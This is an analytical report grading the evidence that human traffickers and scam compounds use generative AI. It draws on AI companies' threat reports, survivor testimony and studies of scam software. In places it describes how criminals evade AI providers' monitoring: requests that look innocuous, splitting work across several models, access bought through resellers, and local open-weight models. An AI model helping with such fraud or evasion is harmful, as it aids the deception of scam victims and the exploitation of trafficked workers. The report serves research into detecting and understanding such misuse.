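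The February 2025 romance scam has slightly more bearing on trafficking because Meta found that related activity came from a compound. Meta holds records that OpenAI does not, so its finding adds evidence to OpenAI's view. But neither company is reported to have found forced labour there.

"Date Bait" was a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to help track the performance of departments with names such as "Reception Team". One user asking for tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". This might suggest he was a willing, salaried employee, although a trafficked worker may also receive some pay. "False Witness" used fake law firms to cheat people who had already lost money to other scams. OpenAI does not describe that operation's workforce.

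### Anthropic's reports and its count of 193

Anthropic's August 2025 report does not mention trafficking. Its cases include data extortion, ransomware, stolen credit cards and false identities. The Telegram bot for romance scammers may be the most relevant case. It had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. Some of those users may have been working in scam compounds, but Anthropic did not identify any. In another case, North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. Anthropic treats this as sanctions evasion and does not discuss whether the workers were free to refuse.

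The September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of Claude's abilities by rival developers. Trafficking is not one of them. In the scam case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these profiles talked to at least 25,000 people.

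The studio also recruited real people, who made video calls and sent replies that another AI model had suggested. Anthropic describes them as gig workers who were paid for each message or call and could cash out once they had earned a small amount. Like workers in scam compounds, they deceived lonely strangers for money with the help of AI. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they were held against their will, so the case is evidence of fraud, not trafficking.

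Anthropic's statistics include trafficking as part of a larger category. The company reports suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity that acts as a clearing house for such reports. It sent 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. In 12,614 of these, a file matched known abuse material, and in another 2,018 an automated classifier flagged material that was not already known. Another 193 were "other" reports, which Anthropic defines as reports for grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor.

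Anthropic publishes only one total for the four kinds of report, so the number about trafficking could be anything from 0 to 193, and nothing else on the page narrows the range. The three published categories also add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained, more than the "other" category contains.

Even an exact figure would not give the number of traffickers using Claude. Each report records a suspicion, and several reports could concern the same user. A reported user might have described or uploaded something without asking Claude to generate anything. The reports also cover only children, so the count leaves out adult victims.

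### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta also investigate misuse, and OpenAI draws on their work. In February 2025, OpenAI cited Microsoft and Google on a scheme, possibly linked to North Korea, in which people got jobs under false identities. It welcomed recent reports by Google and Anthropic in the June 2025 edition of its threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Meta supplied tips and traced the Cambodian compound from activity on its own platform.

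None of these references is about a trafficker using an AI model made by Google, Microsoft or Meta. The Poipet case involved ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that traffickers use Gemini, Copilot or Llama. Showing that they do would take evidence from those companies or from another source that could observe the use directly.

### What company records can prove and what they miss

Company records are good evidence of what people asked an AI model to do. They can also show how a criminal group operates, because users paste in internal documents that few outsiders would otherwise see, such as a scam centre's dormitory list or its record of fines.

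The documents may still be wrong. OpenAI cautioned in its February 2026 report that its main evidence on the impact of "Date Bait" was what the scammers had typed. Their inputs suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. A team leader reporting to his boss has reason to exaggerate earnings, but less reason to invent a worker's debt. Even an accurate record of the debt would not show whether the worker had agreed to it or whether anyone was stopping him from leaving.

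A company also has to recognise the misuse, and a trafficker's requests could look as ordinary as the dating-app studio's did. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

The way companies find cases probably affects which traffickers they catch. Scam compounds contact large numbers of strangers, so WhatsApp can notice them and pass on a lead. A man who uses a chatbot to write one advert, then forces the woman who answers it into prostitution, leaves much less for a company to notice. The signs of trafficking in OpenAI's cases all come from scam operations, but this does not mean other traffickers use AI less.

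Criminals can also divide their work between several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a different model to suggest replies to its gig workers, and a third to edit pictures. It bought much of its access through resellers in China, which made the studio harder to identify. Each AI company saw only part of the operation until Anthropic shared its findings. Software sold to scam compounds can also hide them, because the AI company may see only the software seller's account.

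Open-weight models may leave no company records. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a user had asked ChatGPT for help debugging a social media surveillance tool. The tool ran a version of Meta's Llama through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, and OpenAI learned of it only because of the user's request. In a later case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him. If a scam compound ran its own model in this way, AI companies could not see how it used the model.

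Outsiders do not know how many cases remain unpublished. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of misuse. In the Poipet post, the company lists human trafficking among the activities it detects and disrupts. This suggests it may have found other cases, but the company gives no number.

The companies also choose what to disclose about themselves. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that ChatGPT does more good than harm, and it estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams. It published this figure without explaining how it made the estimate. Someone outside the company would ideally review the Poipet evidence too, though this is no reason to assume that evidence is false.

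Outsiders can check some of these cases more fully than others. Anthropic published web domains and app names for the dating network, and OpenAI named two of the fake employers in "Wrong Number", which other people had already reported as scams. For Poipet, OpenAI published redacted adverts but did not name a company or building or give a phone number. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting a police investigation, but a shelter that houses survivors from Poipet cannot check whether the recruiter in the adverts is the one who contacted the survivors.

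## What survivors, leaked files and software show about scam compounds

In July 2026, OpenAI described a scam network in Cambodia. It could read what people in the network typed into ChatGPT, but it could not identify anyone the network was holding captive. Workers who have left scam compounds can describe the captivity, and some of them used AI there. Since 2025, journalists have interviewed several of these workers, and researchers have taken apart programs that scammers used.

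Trafficked workers in scam compounds use AI to defraud strangers. Operators may also use it to control the workers, and recruiters may use it to bring workers in.

| Use of AI | Best evidence | Grade of the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficked workers defraud strangers with it | Accounts from workers in several compounds | First-hand testimony |
| Operators control workers with it | Records of debts and fines in OpenAI's July 2026 case; programs with monitoring features | Institutional statement |
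| Recruiters bring workers in with it | Job adverts in OpenAI's July 2026 case | Institutional statement |

The best evidence of generative AI use in trafficking concerns fraud by trafficked workers, but it is the least useful for understanding how people are trapped. A compound can lock up and beat workers whether or not it gives them a chatbot.

### Workers who used ChatGPT

The most detailed account comes from Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, in Reuters' *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (2025). A Kenyan recruitment agency promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. He says captors seized him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar with heavily armed guards. He spent four months there and got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off the compound's electricity and his captors had to release some of the workers.

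Okindo worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, all at desktop computers. He said that many of them used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages that would trick Americans into fake cryptocurrency investments. He targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their adverts on property websites. He posed as a Texan cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean grower who had grown rich on cryptocurrency, and he got the local expressions from ChatGPT. When an agent quizzed him about cryptocurrency or a town's housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used the answer.

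He describes what he typed and what came back, so his account is good first-hand testimony that he used a chatbot and not just a translator. It also suggests why an AI company might miss such a user. OpenAI told Reuters that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules, but asking about house prices doesn't break any rules.

Reuters could not verify his full account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him, confirmed that he was one of several Kenyans who left scam compounds in early 2025. His story also broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers Reuters had interviewed. This supports his account of captivity more than his account of using ChatGPT, because Reuters does not report that HAART or the other labourers confirmed the chatbot details. OpenAI declined to discuss his case.

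Two Burmese men told Reuters anonymously that they had used ChatGPT in other compounds. One, who was forced to work as a romance scammer in 2022, said the release of ChatGPT that year transformed his job. He said he could court dozens of people at once with AI-written poems and flirtatious messages, and that the writing made them "trust more in us". ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so he either used it within weeks of its release or stayed in the compound into 2023. Reuters does not say when he left. It also does not describe the second man's work or say whether he was forced to do it.

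The romance scammer did the same job with and without ChatGPT, so his account is some evidence that AI made a difference to the fraud, at least to how many people one worker could handle. Okindo could not make that comparison, and his bosses also gave him scripts for each day of a week-long scam, so he would have had guidance even without a chatbot.

### The KT and 007TG programs

Some compounds use programs made for managing large numbers of conversations, with AI models built in. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates conflict and security, published the fullest study of these programs, *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), on 25 February 2026. Di Girolamo worked on it with Erika Kinetz, a reporter at the Associated Press.

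They began by interviewing scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines about the programs they used. From these interviews they identified two sets of programs, KT Smart Translation and a suite sold by a company called 007TG. The study does not give the number of interviewees or how many were trafficked, though it notes that some workers in compounds are there voluntarily. The 007TG suite had 13 products, and Di Girolamo picked SCRM Champion and CloudSeven because data on them was available. The interviews are therefore evidence that scammers in the Philippines used 007TG's suite, but not that any of them used CloudSeven.

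KT lets one person run accounts on 14 social media platforms from a single window and translates the chats into more than 100 languages. It also has four chatbots. A user can give one of them facts about a profession, and it suggests replies that suit someone in that profession. SCRM Champion (the letters probably stand for "social customer relationship management") brings together 15 platforms, drafts automatic replies and keeps a record of each target, so that one scammer can hand a target to another. CloudSeven, which is for employers, takes random screenshots of employees' desktops and logs their hours. Its website advertised AI-generated reports on their behaviour.

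Di Girolamo identified the AI models in these programs in different ways, and some of the methods are better than others.

| Program | How he identified the AI | What he could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Read the part of the code that runs on the user's computer; asked two chatbots which model they used | Who owns KT |
| SCRM Champion | Read the maker's list of outside services, which includes OpenAI | Which models it uses, because its code is encrypted |
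| CloudSeven | Read the part of the code that runs on the user's computer, which names over 20 models and providers | Whether the monitoring component uses any of them |

The weakest method was asking the chatbots which model they ran on. Two of KT's bots answered GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and the study treats this as confirmation. But chatbots are often wrong about which model they are, and a developer can instruct one to give any answer. KT's developer had evidently given the roleplay bot instructions about its identity, since the bot would not discuss who had made it. A record of the program contacting OpenAI's servers would have been more convincing.

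CloudSeven's code lists Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and many other AI models. This shows which models the program was built to call, but not whether any customer called them. A developer can also get a list like this by adding an open-source component that supports many models, so the list's length is a poor guide to how much AI the program uses.

Other researchers would now struggle to repeat the work on 007TG. In December 2025, the company announced that hackers had compromised its servers and that it was closing. Its websites and Telegram channels disappeared, though archived copies of many pages survive.

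Di Girolamo hedges several of his main conclusions. He writes that KT's chatbots "likely" help scammers deceive their targets, and that developers "may be designing" such tools for scammers on purpose. There are good reasons for the suspicion. Both companies advertised heavily on Telegram, and KT's websites carried apparently invented testimonials under photographs taken from LinkedIn. KT's menus also come in languages including Amharic, Oromo, Nepali, Sinhala and Mizo, which suits a compound's workforce better than a typical Chinese exporter's. On the other hand, Alibaba Cloud listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its marketplace for business software. C4ADS's web page says the companies' marketing "likely" targets criminals, but the study's own summary omits that word.

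### Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil's records

Four months after the C4ADS study, the Associated Press (AP) published the results of a joint investigation with FRONTLINE, an American documentary series. KPBS's television listing, *FRONTLINE* (2026), gives 29 September as the premiere date of the resulting film, *Scammed*. AP's findings about the software come from its work with C4ADS, so the study, the news stories and the film count as one source on that subject.

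AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) centres on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from Kerala in southern India, whom traffickers took to a scam compound in Myanmar. He posed online as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. He smuggled out records that, according to AP, show he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

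If he had 100 conversations going and spent four days on each, he could get through about 750 people in a month. Most of the 50,000 therefore probably received a first message and little else, unless the records also cover his colleagues' work. The figure is good evidence of how industrial the work was, but it does not measure what AI added, because sending first messages in bulk does not require generative AI.

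The evidence that he was trafficked is strong. A photograph in AP's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) shows him holding a picture of injuries that he said came from a beating for underperformance at the Tai Chang compound. AP also notes that rescued trafficking victims had reported torture and beatings at Tai Chang by soldiers of the armed group that controls the area. The US Treasury sanctioned that group in November 2025.

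The evidence that he used generative AI is less direct. AP describes his software as built with American companies' AI models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, summarises AP's story and identifies the software as KT. He almost certainly relied on machine translation, since his targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina, and he gave his interview to AP in Malayalam. But KT lets users choose between ChatGPT and three translators that predate it, Google Translate, DeepL and the Korean service Papago. His use of KT therefore makes it quite likely, but not certain, that a chatbot handled his messages.

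After AP shared information with OpenAI, the company banned three accounts that had been using its models to support online scams, according to AP. The ban gives some outside support to the claim that scammers used OpenAI's models, because OpenAI could check its own logs. It does not connect the accounts to Koorimannil, and the people behind them may not have been trafficking anyone.

Payment records also show that scammers bought some of the software. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, examined the buyers' wallets for AP. The AI Incident Database reports that the wallets linked 007TG to at least four scam networks that had received at least $75 million in total, but that nobody knows how much of the money was due to 007TG. The database lists the KT and 007TG stories as two incidents, although both come from one investigation, so anyone counting entries would count that investigation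 twice.

AP's other evidence is extensive, but most of it is not about traffickers' use of generative AI. AP had tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs from scam centres, and it interviewed 58 scam victims and three dozen current and former scammers. In describing its methods, AP does not specify how many of the scammers were trafficked or had used AI.

AP also analysed 202,013 internet connections made by devices at four Myanmar compounds, including KK Park and Tai Chang. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, had obtained the data, which companies collect for advertising. Each record gives a device's location and its internet address, which AP used to identify the internet provider. The data is useful evidence about providers such as Starlink, but it doesn't show what each connection was used for, so it can't show whether anyone used AI.

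### Deepfakes and the WIRED leak

Another captive worker leaked a large set of files to the magazine WIRED. Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound* describes how he emailed the reporter Andy Greenberg while still inside a cryptocurrency romance scam operation in the Golden Triangle, where Laos, Myanmar and Thailand meet. He asked Greenberg to call him Red Bull and has since revealed his name, Mohammad Muzahir.

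According to Cybersecurity Ventures' *Scam Compound Trafficking Victim to Cybercrime Whistleblower*, Muzahir worked 15-hour shifts and used AI deepfakes to pose as wealthy women. He is a first-hand witness, and his captivity fits what other survivors describe. But Cybersecurity Ventures is relaying a blog post by the radio host Kim Komando, so its account of the deepfakes is third-hand. Messages that bosses and workers wrote at the time would be much better evidence. Anyone who cites the WIRED leak as proof of AI use should be able to point to the message that shows it.

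Software exists that could do what Muzahir describes. 404 Media's *'HELLO BOSS'* reports on Haotian AI, a program marketed to scammers that changes a person's face live on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams. 404 Media obtained a copy, and its reporter watched his own face appear on someone else's body during a Teams call. This test shows that the program works, but not that trafficked workers use it. It also isn't evidence that compounds use chatbots, because Haotian AI is face-swapping software.

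The Vibes' *Malaysian duped by friend, forced into 'love scam' syndicate in Laos* (2025) describes another trafficked man and reports that the syndicate used AI to "profile and manipulate" its targets. The trafficking claim is specific, but "AI" could mean a chatbot, a deepfake program or a searchable database. He would need to be asked what the software did before being counted among the survivors who used generative AI.

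The interviews are convincing evidence that trafficked workers have used AI to defraud strangers. Reuters and AP each heard this from workers they had found separately, in different compounds. Okindo's account and the Burmese romance scammer's are the clearest, because both men named the chatbot and described what they got from it.

### Whether operators monitor workers with AI

C4ADS makes its most striking claim in a heading, "Automated Monitoring Controls a Workforce of Trafficking Victims". The study's summary says only that such tools "can" control these workers. The heading would be true if a compound had used AI monitoring on people who were not free to leave. Di Girolamo shows only that a company sold a monitoring program and advertised it as using AI.

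CloudSeven's AI-generated reports are known mainly from its maker's description. A separate file in the code handles the monitoring, and Di Girolamo could not determine which AI models, "if any", that file uses. The program may have sent screenshots to a language model for analysis, as its website implied, or it may only have stored them and used the AI models for some other feature. Office software has long taken screenshots and recorded hours without AI.

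The study also does not report that any compound ran CloudSeven. It cites a UN news story and a UNODC report from 2023 on the conditions in which trafficked scammers work. These are reasonable sources for the claim that managers watch their workers closely, but not for claims about which monitoring program they use.

The study's summary also mentions sentiment analysis, in which software estimates a person's mood from their words. The body of the study describes it as tracking the mood of the fraud targets, which might help a manager judge how well a worker is doing, but someone who read only the summary could easily think it tracks the mood of the captive workers. The summary also attributes the feature to CloudSeven, whereas the body attributes it to SCRM Champion. The source is a promotional article by SCRM Champion's maker, and Di Girolamo notes that the archived copy is unavailable.

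KT is a more plausible example of AI helping to control workers, although C4ADS gives less attention to this use of it. The program records every chat and can translate the logs into Chinese at any time, so a Chinese-speaking supervisor could check what an Indian worker had written to a Turkish pastry chef without knowing either language. The supervisor might use ChatGPT or one of the older translators.

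Koorimannil, a trafficked worker, reportedly used KT. According to the AI Incident Database, which qualifies its account with "reportedly", the system monitored workers' performance while he used it, and his captors beat him for poor results. He eventually paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, for his release. If supervisors used KT's figures to decide whom to beat, the software was part of the coercion. But a program can count messages or replies without AI, and no published detail shows that a model assessed his work.

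Some compounds probably use KT's logs to supervise trafficked workers, since managers who buy the program can see the logs. The claim that generative AI does the supervising is an institutional statement based largely on a vendor's advertising. OpenAI's July 2026 case is better evidence that AI is used to control workers, because the company itself saw users keeping records of debts and fines with ChatGPT.

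### Whether compounds recruit with AI

None of the survivors' accounts contains evidence that AI helped recruit them. Okindo went through a local agency. Muzahir heard about an IT job in Laos from a friend of a friend, and the Malaysian man in The Vibes' story was also recruited by a friend. These are few cases, and journalists did not choose them to be representative, but they give reason to doubt that recruitment usually starts with AI.

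In *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), Myanmar Witness, which investigates abuses using satellite images and online material, identified 137 suspected compounds in Southeast Asia, 102 of them in Myanmar. About half showed signs of forced labour, trafficking, torture or other abuse. The group found that recruiters post false job adverts on Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and Viber, and increasingly use TikTok to reach younger people. These platforms carry adverts whether a person or AI wrote them.

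The same study lists "'AI model' recruitment" among the ways AI is changing the compounds. The phrase probably refers to compounds hiring people as "AI models", who appear on video calls behind face-swap software, rather than to recruitment by an AI model. In that case, AI has created a job that compounds recruit for, but the recruiters may not use AI themselves. The same sentence also lists Starlink, a satellite internet service, as an example of AI's influence, so it is not a reliable guide to what the researchers found about AI.

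Di Girolamo makes a different argument about recruitment. Because AI can translate, he writes, scam operators can now recruit workers "regardless of their language skills". KT's long list of menu languages is consistent with this. But his source is a 2024 announcement of the brief by the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office, so his study repeats their argument rather than independently confirming it. Even if he is right, AI would widen the pool of useful workers by translating their messages to fraud targets, and recruiters might still find those workers as they did before.

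The best evidence of AI in recruitment for scam compounds is therefore the job adverts in OpenAI's July 2026 case, whose images users made with the company's models. Survivors' silence about AI is only weak evidence against its use, because people who answer an advert can rarely tell whether AI wrote it. Survivors whom operators forced to recruit others are the most likely to know, because they may have written the messages themselves.

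## What the UN, Europol and other international bodies base their statements on

Survivors of scam compounds have described using AI to defraud strangers, but have not described being recruited with it. UNODC, INTERPOL and the OSCE (jointly with the Bali Process Regional Support Office) have all stated that AI helps traffickers recruit, but without pointing to a case that a reader could look up.

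Agencies often mention recruitment alongside online fraud and fake sexual images. The evidence on fraud is much better than the evidence on recruitment, because trafficked workers have described the fraud first-hand. Mentioning both in one sentence can therefore make the recruitment claim look stronger than it is. The table below covers only recruitment.

| Body | Claim about AI and recruitment | Basis given | Grade |
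|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE and Bali Process office, November 2024 | AI is increasingly a tool for recruiting people into scam centres | None | Institutional statement |
| INTERPOL, June 2025 | AI has "reportedly" produced fake job adverts | Unnamed reports | Institutional statement |
| UNODC, November 2026 | AI makes recruitment easier | Court cases and statistics, with no AI case singled out | Institutional statement |
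| UNODC, November 2026 | AI could help traffickers find vulnerable people | None reported | Projection |

### The OSCE and Bali Process brief

*New Frontiers*, the November 2024 joint brief by the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office, is the natural baseline because later writers still cite it. Phil Bennett, a consultant on counter-trafficking technology, was the lead author, and experts from several countries contributed. The brief acknowledges that there was "very little research" and describes AI in scam centres as no more than a "situational tool". It says that criminals' use of AI for deepfakes, disinformation, financial fraud and hacking was already well documented, but that traffickers' use of it was "not as well understood".

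Most of the brief therefore consists of scenarios for how a trafficker might use AI to translate live conversations, write adverts and fake personas, and make deepfakes. Each comes with a graph of how the cost and skill required might change over time. The graphs plot estimates and are marked "not to scale", so reproducing them as data would be misleading. The test in which a small model translated a threat is also a projection.

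The brief has 36 endnotes. The ones supporting its claims about what criminals do or could do with AI mostly cite press stories about crimes other than trafficking.

| Claim in the brief | Source in the endnote | Subject, judging by the title |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI translation to deceive | CBS News | Internet fraud and romance scams |
| AI agents could find and approach victims on social networks | The Guardian, reporting Europol | Dating and social media fraud |
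| A cloned voice lets a criminal pose as a trusted person | The New Yorker | A scam using a loved one's voice |
| Some scammers use deepfake photos and video | 60 Minutes Australia | Trafficking victims tortured into scamming |
| AI can produce false documents and identities | Kaspersky | Fraudsters getting past identity checks |

Only the 60 Minutes programme is about trafficked people. It may well contain first-hand testimony, but the brief cites it for the deepfakes that scammers show their targets, which are a use of AI in the exploitation stage rather than in recruitment.

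The brief's strongest claims about recruitment appear in a box on scam centres. The box states that AI has let traffickers write fluently in less common languages, whose speakers had been somewhat protected because few recruiters knew those languages, and that recruiters no longer need people with particular language skills. Neither claim has an endnote. The experts who contributed may have told the OSCE about real cases, and the foreword refers to "early instances" of AI use in scam centres, but readers cannot tell whether any of these involved recruitment. The box also describes the developments as still in their infancy, and people who quote it should include that qualification.

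A month later, in December 2024, UNODC's executive director was much less cautious, saying that AI was giving traffickers new tools and that more sophisticated criminal groups were "taking full advantage". Research is unlikely to have grown from "very little" to enough to support that claim in a month. The remark is an institutional statement with no visible basis, made in a general call for better criminal justice.

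### UNODC's Global Report of November 2026

A documented case would be most likely to appear in UNODC's *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2026*, which draws on official statistics from 152 countries and more than 1,200 court case narratives that governments supplied. But its press release, reproduced in the Desdemona Despair blog post *UN report* (2026), mentions AI only once, in the opening sentence, where UNODC writes that "technology, including artificial intelligence" is transforming how traffickers exploit and profit from victims.

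That sentence could be true even if AI had contributed almost nothing, because "technology, including artificial intelligence" would cover a case where a thousand traffickers moved to Telegram and one tried a chatbot. The release then names social media, dating apps, online games and encrypted messaging as tools that traffickers use, and most of the rest covers victim numbers, scam compounds and convictions. In the remarks quoted in Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026), UNODC head Monica Juma speaks only of "technology" and "digital tools". UN News made the release's opening sentence stronger. Its story, republished as Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026), says that AI and other emerging technology are bringing about "a radical transformation", but gives no further detail about AI.

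The agency story in The Straits Times shows how AI can end up listed alongside better-documented tools. It quotes a sentence from the report that begins "Evidence from various world regions" and names the same four kinds of platform, without AI. The next sentence, which says criminals increasingly use AI and deepfakes to recruit and manipulate victims, is the news agency's paraphrase, and the word "evidence" in the quotation does not apply to it.

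El Comercio's *Las redes sociales y la IA ayudan a expandir la ‘esclavitud del siglo XXI’* gives the fullest account of what UNODC wrote about AI. According to the Peruvian newspaper, UNODC distinguishes two ways of recruiting online. In "fishing", traffickers post a false job offer and wait for replies. In "hunting", they pick out someone vulnerable and approach them with a job, friendship or feigned romantic interest. UNODC reportedly found that social media and AI make fishing easier and help traffickers reach more people. It was more tentative about hunting, saying that AI could widen it by searching large amounts of data for signs of vulnerability, and could produce fake images for blackmail.

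Other newspapers hedged the same points differently. Infobae's *La ONU alerta esclavitud digital* (2026) says AI "can" help to write false job offers, select victims automatically and make sexual images for blackmail. But El Espectador's *El 33 % de las víctimas de trata con fines de explotación sexual en el mundo son niñas* reports that traffickers do blackmail victims with real or AI-generated intimate material. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Laut neuem UN-Bericht* likewise cites UNODC as saying that criminals use AI to manipulate pictures of victims and put pressure on them. Because the newspapers differ on whether UNODC was predicting or reporting, only the report's own wording is worth quoting.

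Blackmail with fabricated images is the use most likely to be supported by actual cases, because two of these newspapers cite UNODC as saying it already happens. But the phrase "real or AI-generated" would be accurate even if every image in the files were real. The claim remains an institutional statement until UNODC identifies a case in which the image was fake.

The claim that AI helps traffickers find vulnerable people is less well supported. Anja Korenblik, UNODC's head of research, told journalists that AI makes it easier for traffickers to target victims. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, someone who announces a breakup online might then be identified as vulnerable. The scenario is plausible but involves no actual trafficker or victim. The software might not be generative AI either. A program could search posts for phrases such as "we broke up" without generating any text, although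 a language model could do this with more subtlety.

El Espectador describes three of the cases in the report. A Pakistani graduate thought he had found a job and ended up confined in a scam centre in Southeast Asia. Traffickers recruited 14 women and a girl through social media and sexually exploited them in the Philippines. In Brazil, a trafficking network recruited through digital platforms. These cases are good evidence that traffickers recruit online, but the newspaper does not mention AI in any of them, so its account is not evidence that traffickers use AI.

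The same caution applies to a German figure that Infobae repeats. The share of sexual exploitation victims whom traffickers had contacted online rose from 18% in 2022 to 26% in 2024, but this includes all online contact, whether or not the traffickers used generative AI.

UNODC could probably check its court narratives for traffickers' use of AI, since it has already sorted them by other features. Infobae reports that 71% of the convicted traffickers in these narratives belonged to an organised criminal group, but UNODC's press release gives no comparable figure for AI. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because trials are slow and many of the crimes may date from before chatbots were widely used. Judges also have little reason to record which software a trafficker used to write an advert if the victim's testimony is enough to convict.

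### Statements about fraud and sexual images

UNODC's work on Southeast Asia ties AI more clearly to fraud. In July 2026 it published an assessment of organised crime in the region, and Geo News' *Crime gangs snare more than $88bn in scams in Asia-Pacific, says UN* (2026) reports its estimate of scam losses in 2025. *Технології допомагають міжнародним злочинним угрупованням зміцнювати свої позиції* (2026), a story from the Ukrainian agency UNN, summarises the assessment's finding that criminal groups in Asia use AI and other new technology for fraud. UNODC had earlier reported that the syndicates behind scam centres use generative AI and deepfakes to expand fraud and launder the proceeds, according to a paraphrase in *Trapped Behind the Scam*, a page from the security trade fair Milipol.

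These statements are credible because workers from several compounds have independently described using AI on fraud targets. They are evidence about trafficking only where the people doing the work were trafficked, and they do not support the claim that traffickers used AI to bring those people to the compounds.

The distinction is easy to lose in statements for the World Day Against Trafficking in Persons on 30 July, which in 2026 focused on forced scamming. The UN Secretary-General's message on trafficking, in UN Ukraine's *On World Day Against Trafficking in Persons* (2026), credits AI with "helping the fraudsters spread at an alarming speed", which is a claim about fraud. UNODC and the European Union issued a joint statement for the same day, included in CDE Almería's *UNODC and the EU warn of rising human trafficking for criminal activities* (2026). They say that criminals recruit through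 deceptive job adverts and, in the next sentence, that they use "artificial intelligence-facilitated technologies" to expand their operations. This links AI to the operations as a whole, not specifically to the adverts.

Sexual images cause similar confusion. The OSCE and Bali Process brief lists child sexual abuse imagery and pornography among the recent uses of deepfakes. It then lists the "most likely" uses in trafficking, which include fabricating sexual images of a potential victim, possibly a child, to control them. Summarising the passage as "traffickers use AI to make child abuse images" would be wrong, because the brief reports that such images have been made, but their use by traffickers is only a forecast.

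### INTERPOL and the word "reportedly"

INTERPOL made the most specific claim about recruitment. Its *Crime Trend Update* on scam centres, released on 30 June 2025, states that AI "has been reportedly used" to generate convincing fake job adverts that attract trafficking victims. INTERPOL was more definite about fraud, writing that AI use "has been observed" in a growing number of scam cases worldwide, many of them from scam centres in Southeast Asia.

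"Observed" suggests that police had seen AI used in fraud, while "reportedly" suggests that INTERPOL was passing on what others had said about recruitment. In the press release announcing the update, INTERPOL dropped "reportedly" and wrote that AI "has been used" to develop the job adverts. Someone who read only the press release would think INTERPOL was equally sure of both uses. The summary at the top of *Human trafficking on the rise as online scam hubs go global* (2025), by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, shortens the claim further, stating simply that the criminal model "uses AI".

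INTERPOL does not identify the reports behind the claim about adverts. They could be confidential messages from national police forces, which would make the claim much better founded than it looks, or they could be published warnings. One may even be a brief by the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office, which had described AI-written job adverts seven months earlier. Under the Admiralty system, the claim might rate B6, which means that the source is usually reliable but outsiders cannot judge whether the claim is true.

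A year later, OpenAI found that a scam network near Poipet had used ChatGPT to make job adverts. This shows that INTERPOL's claim was plausible, but not that INTERPOL knew of a case in 2025. INTERPOL also wrote of adverts that "attract" victims, but OpenAI did not establish that anyone answered the network's adverts.

### Europol and a claim about Mexican cartels

Writers on trafficking sometimes cite Europol, the EU's police agency, for claims that go beyond what Europol said. *New Frontiers* predicts that AI agents will automate more complicated tasks, including dealing with people, and cites a Europol press release from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. It also warns that such agents could search social networks for potential victims, and cites a 2024 Guardian story about a Europol warning on dating and social media fraud. Traffickers may look for people to exploit using the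 same methods that criminals use to find people to defraud on dating sites, but that is an inference in *New Frontiers*, not a Europol finding about trafficking.

*Artificial Intelligence and the problem of human trafficking*, a post by the Circle Lab, a university laboratory in Toronto, reports that two Mexican cartels, Jalisco New Generation and Sinaloa, have used "smart routing" generative AI tools to plan routes for moving people across borders undetected. The lab attributes this claim to EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme that helps European and Latin American authorities fight organised crime together.

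If EL PACCTO's claim is true, two named cartels have used AI, which is more specific than what most agencies offer. But the claim's connections to trafficking and to generative AI are both weak. Moving people secretly across a border is smuggling unless the cartel means to exploit them, and the post does not describe any exploitation. Generative AI is also an odd choice for planning routes, since ordinary mapping software has long been able to find routes and avoid obstacles. The cartels may have asked a chatbot for advice, or someone may have called older software AI because the term is fashionable. Even a well-documented version of the claim would concern transport, not recruitment. The claim is a second-hand institutional statement, and anyone relying on it would need to ask EL PACCTO how it knows which software the cartels used.

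### Bodies that interview survivors

OHCHR and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, know a good deal about how recruiters work because they talk to people who were recruited. According to AL24 News' *Online Scam Conceals Global Human Trafficking Network, Says UN*, OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem*, published in February 2026, describes fake job offers. Survivors also told OHCHR about posts in ordinary Facebook groups. UN News reported that Amy Pope, who heads IOM, told journalists in July 2026 that recruiters advertise ordinary-looking jobs on social media.

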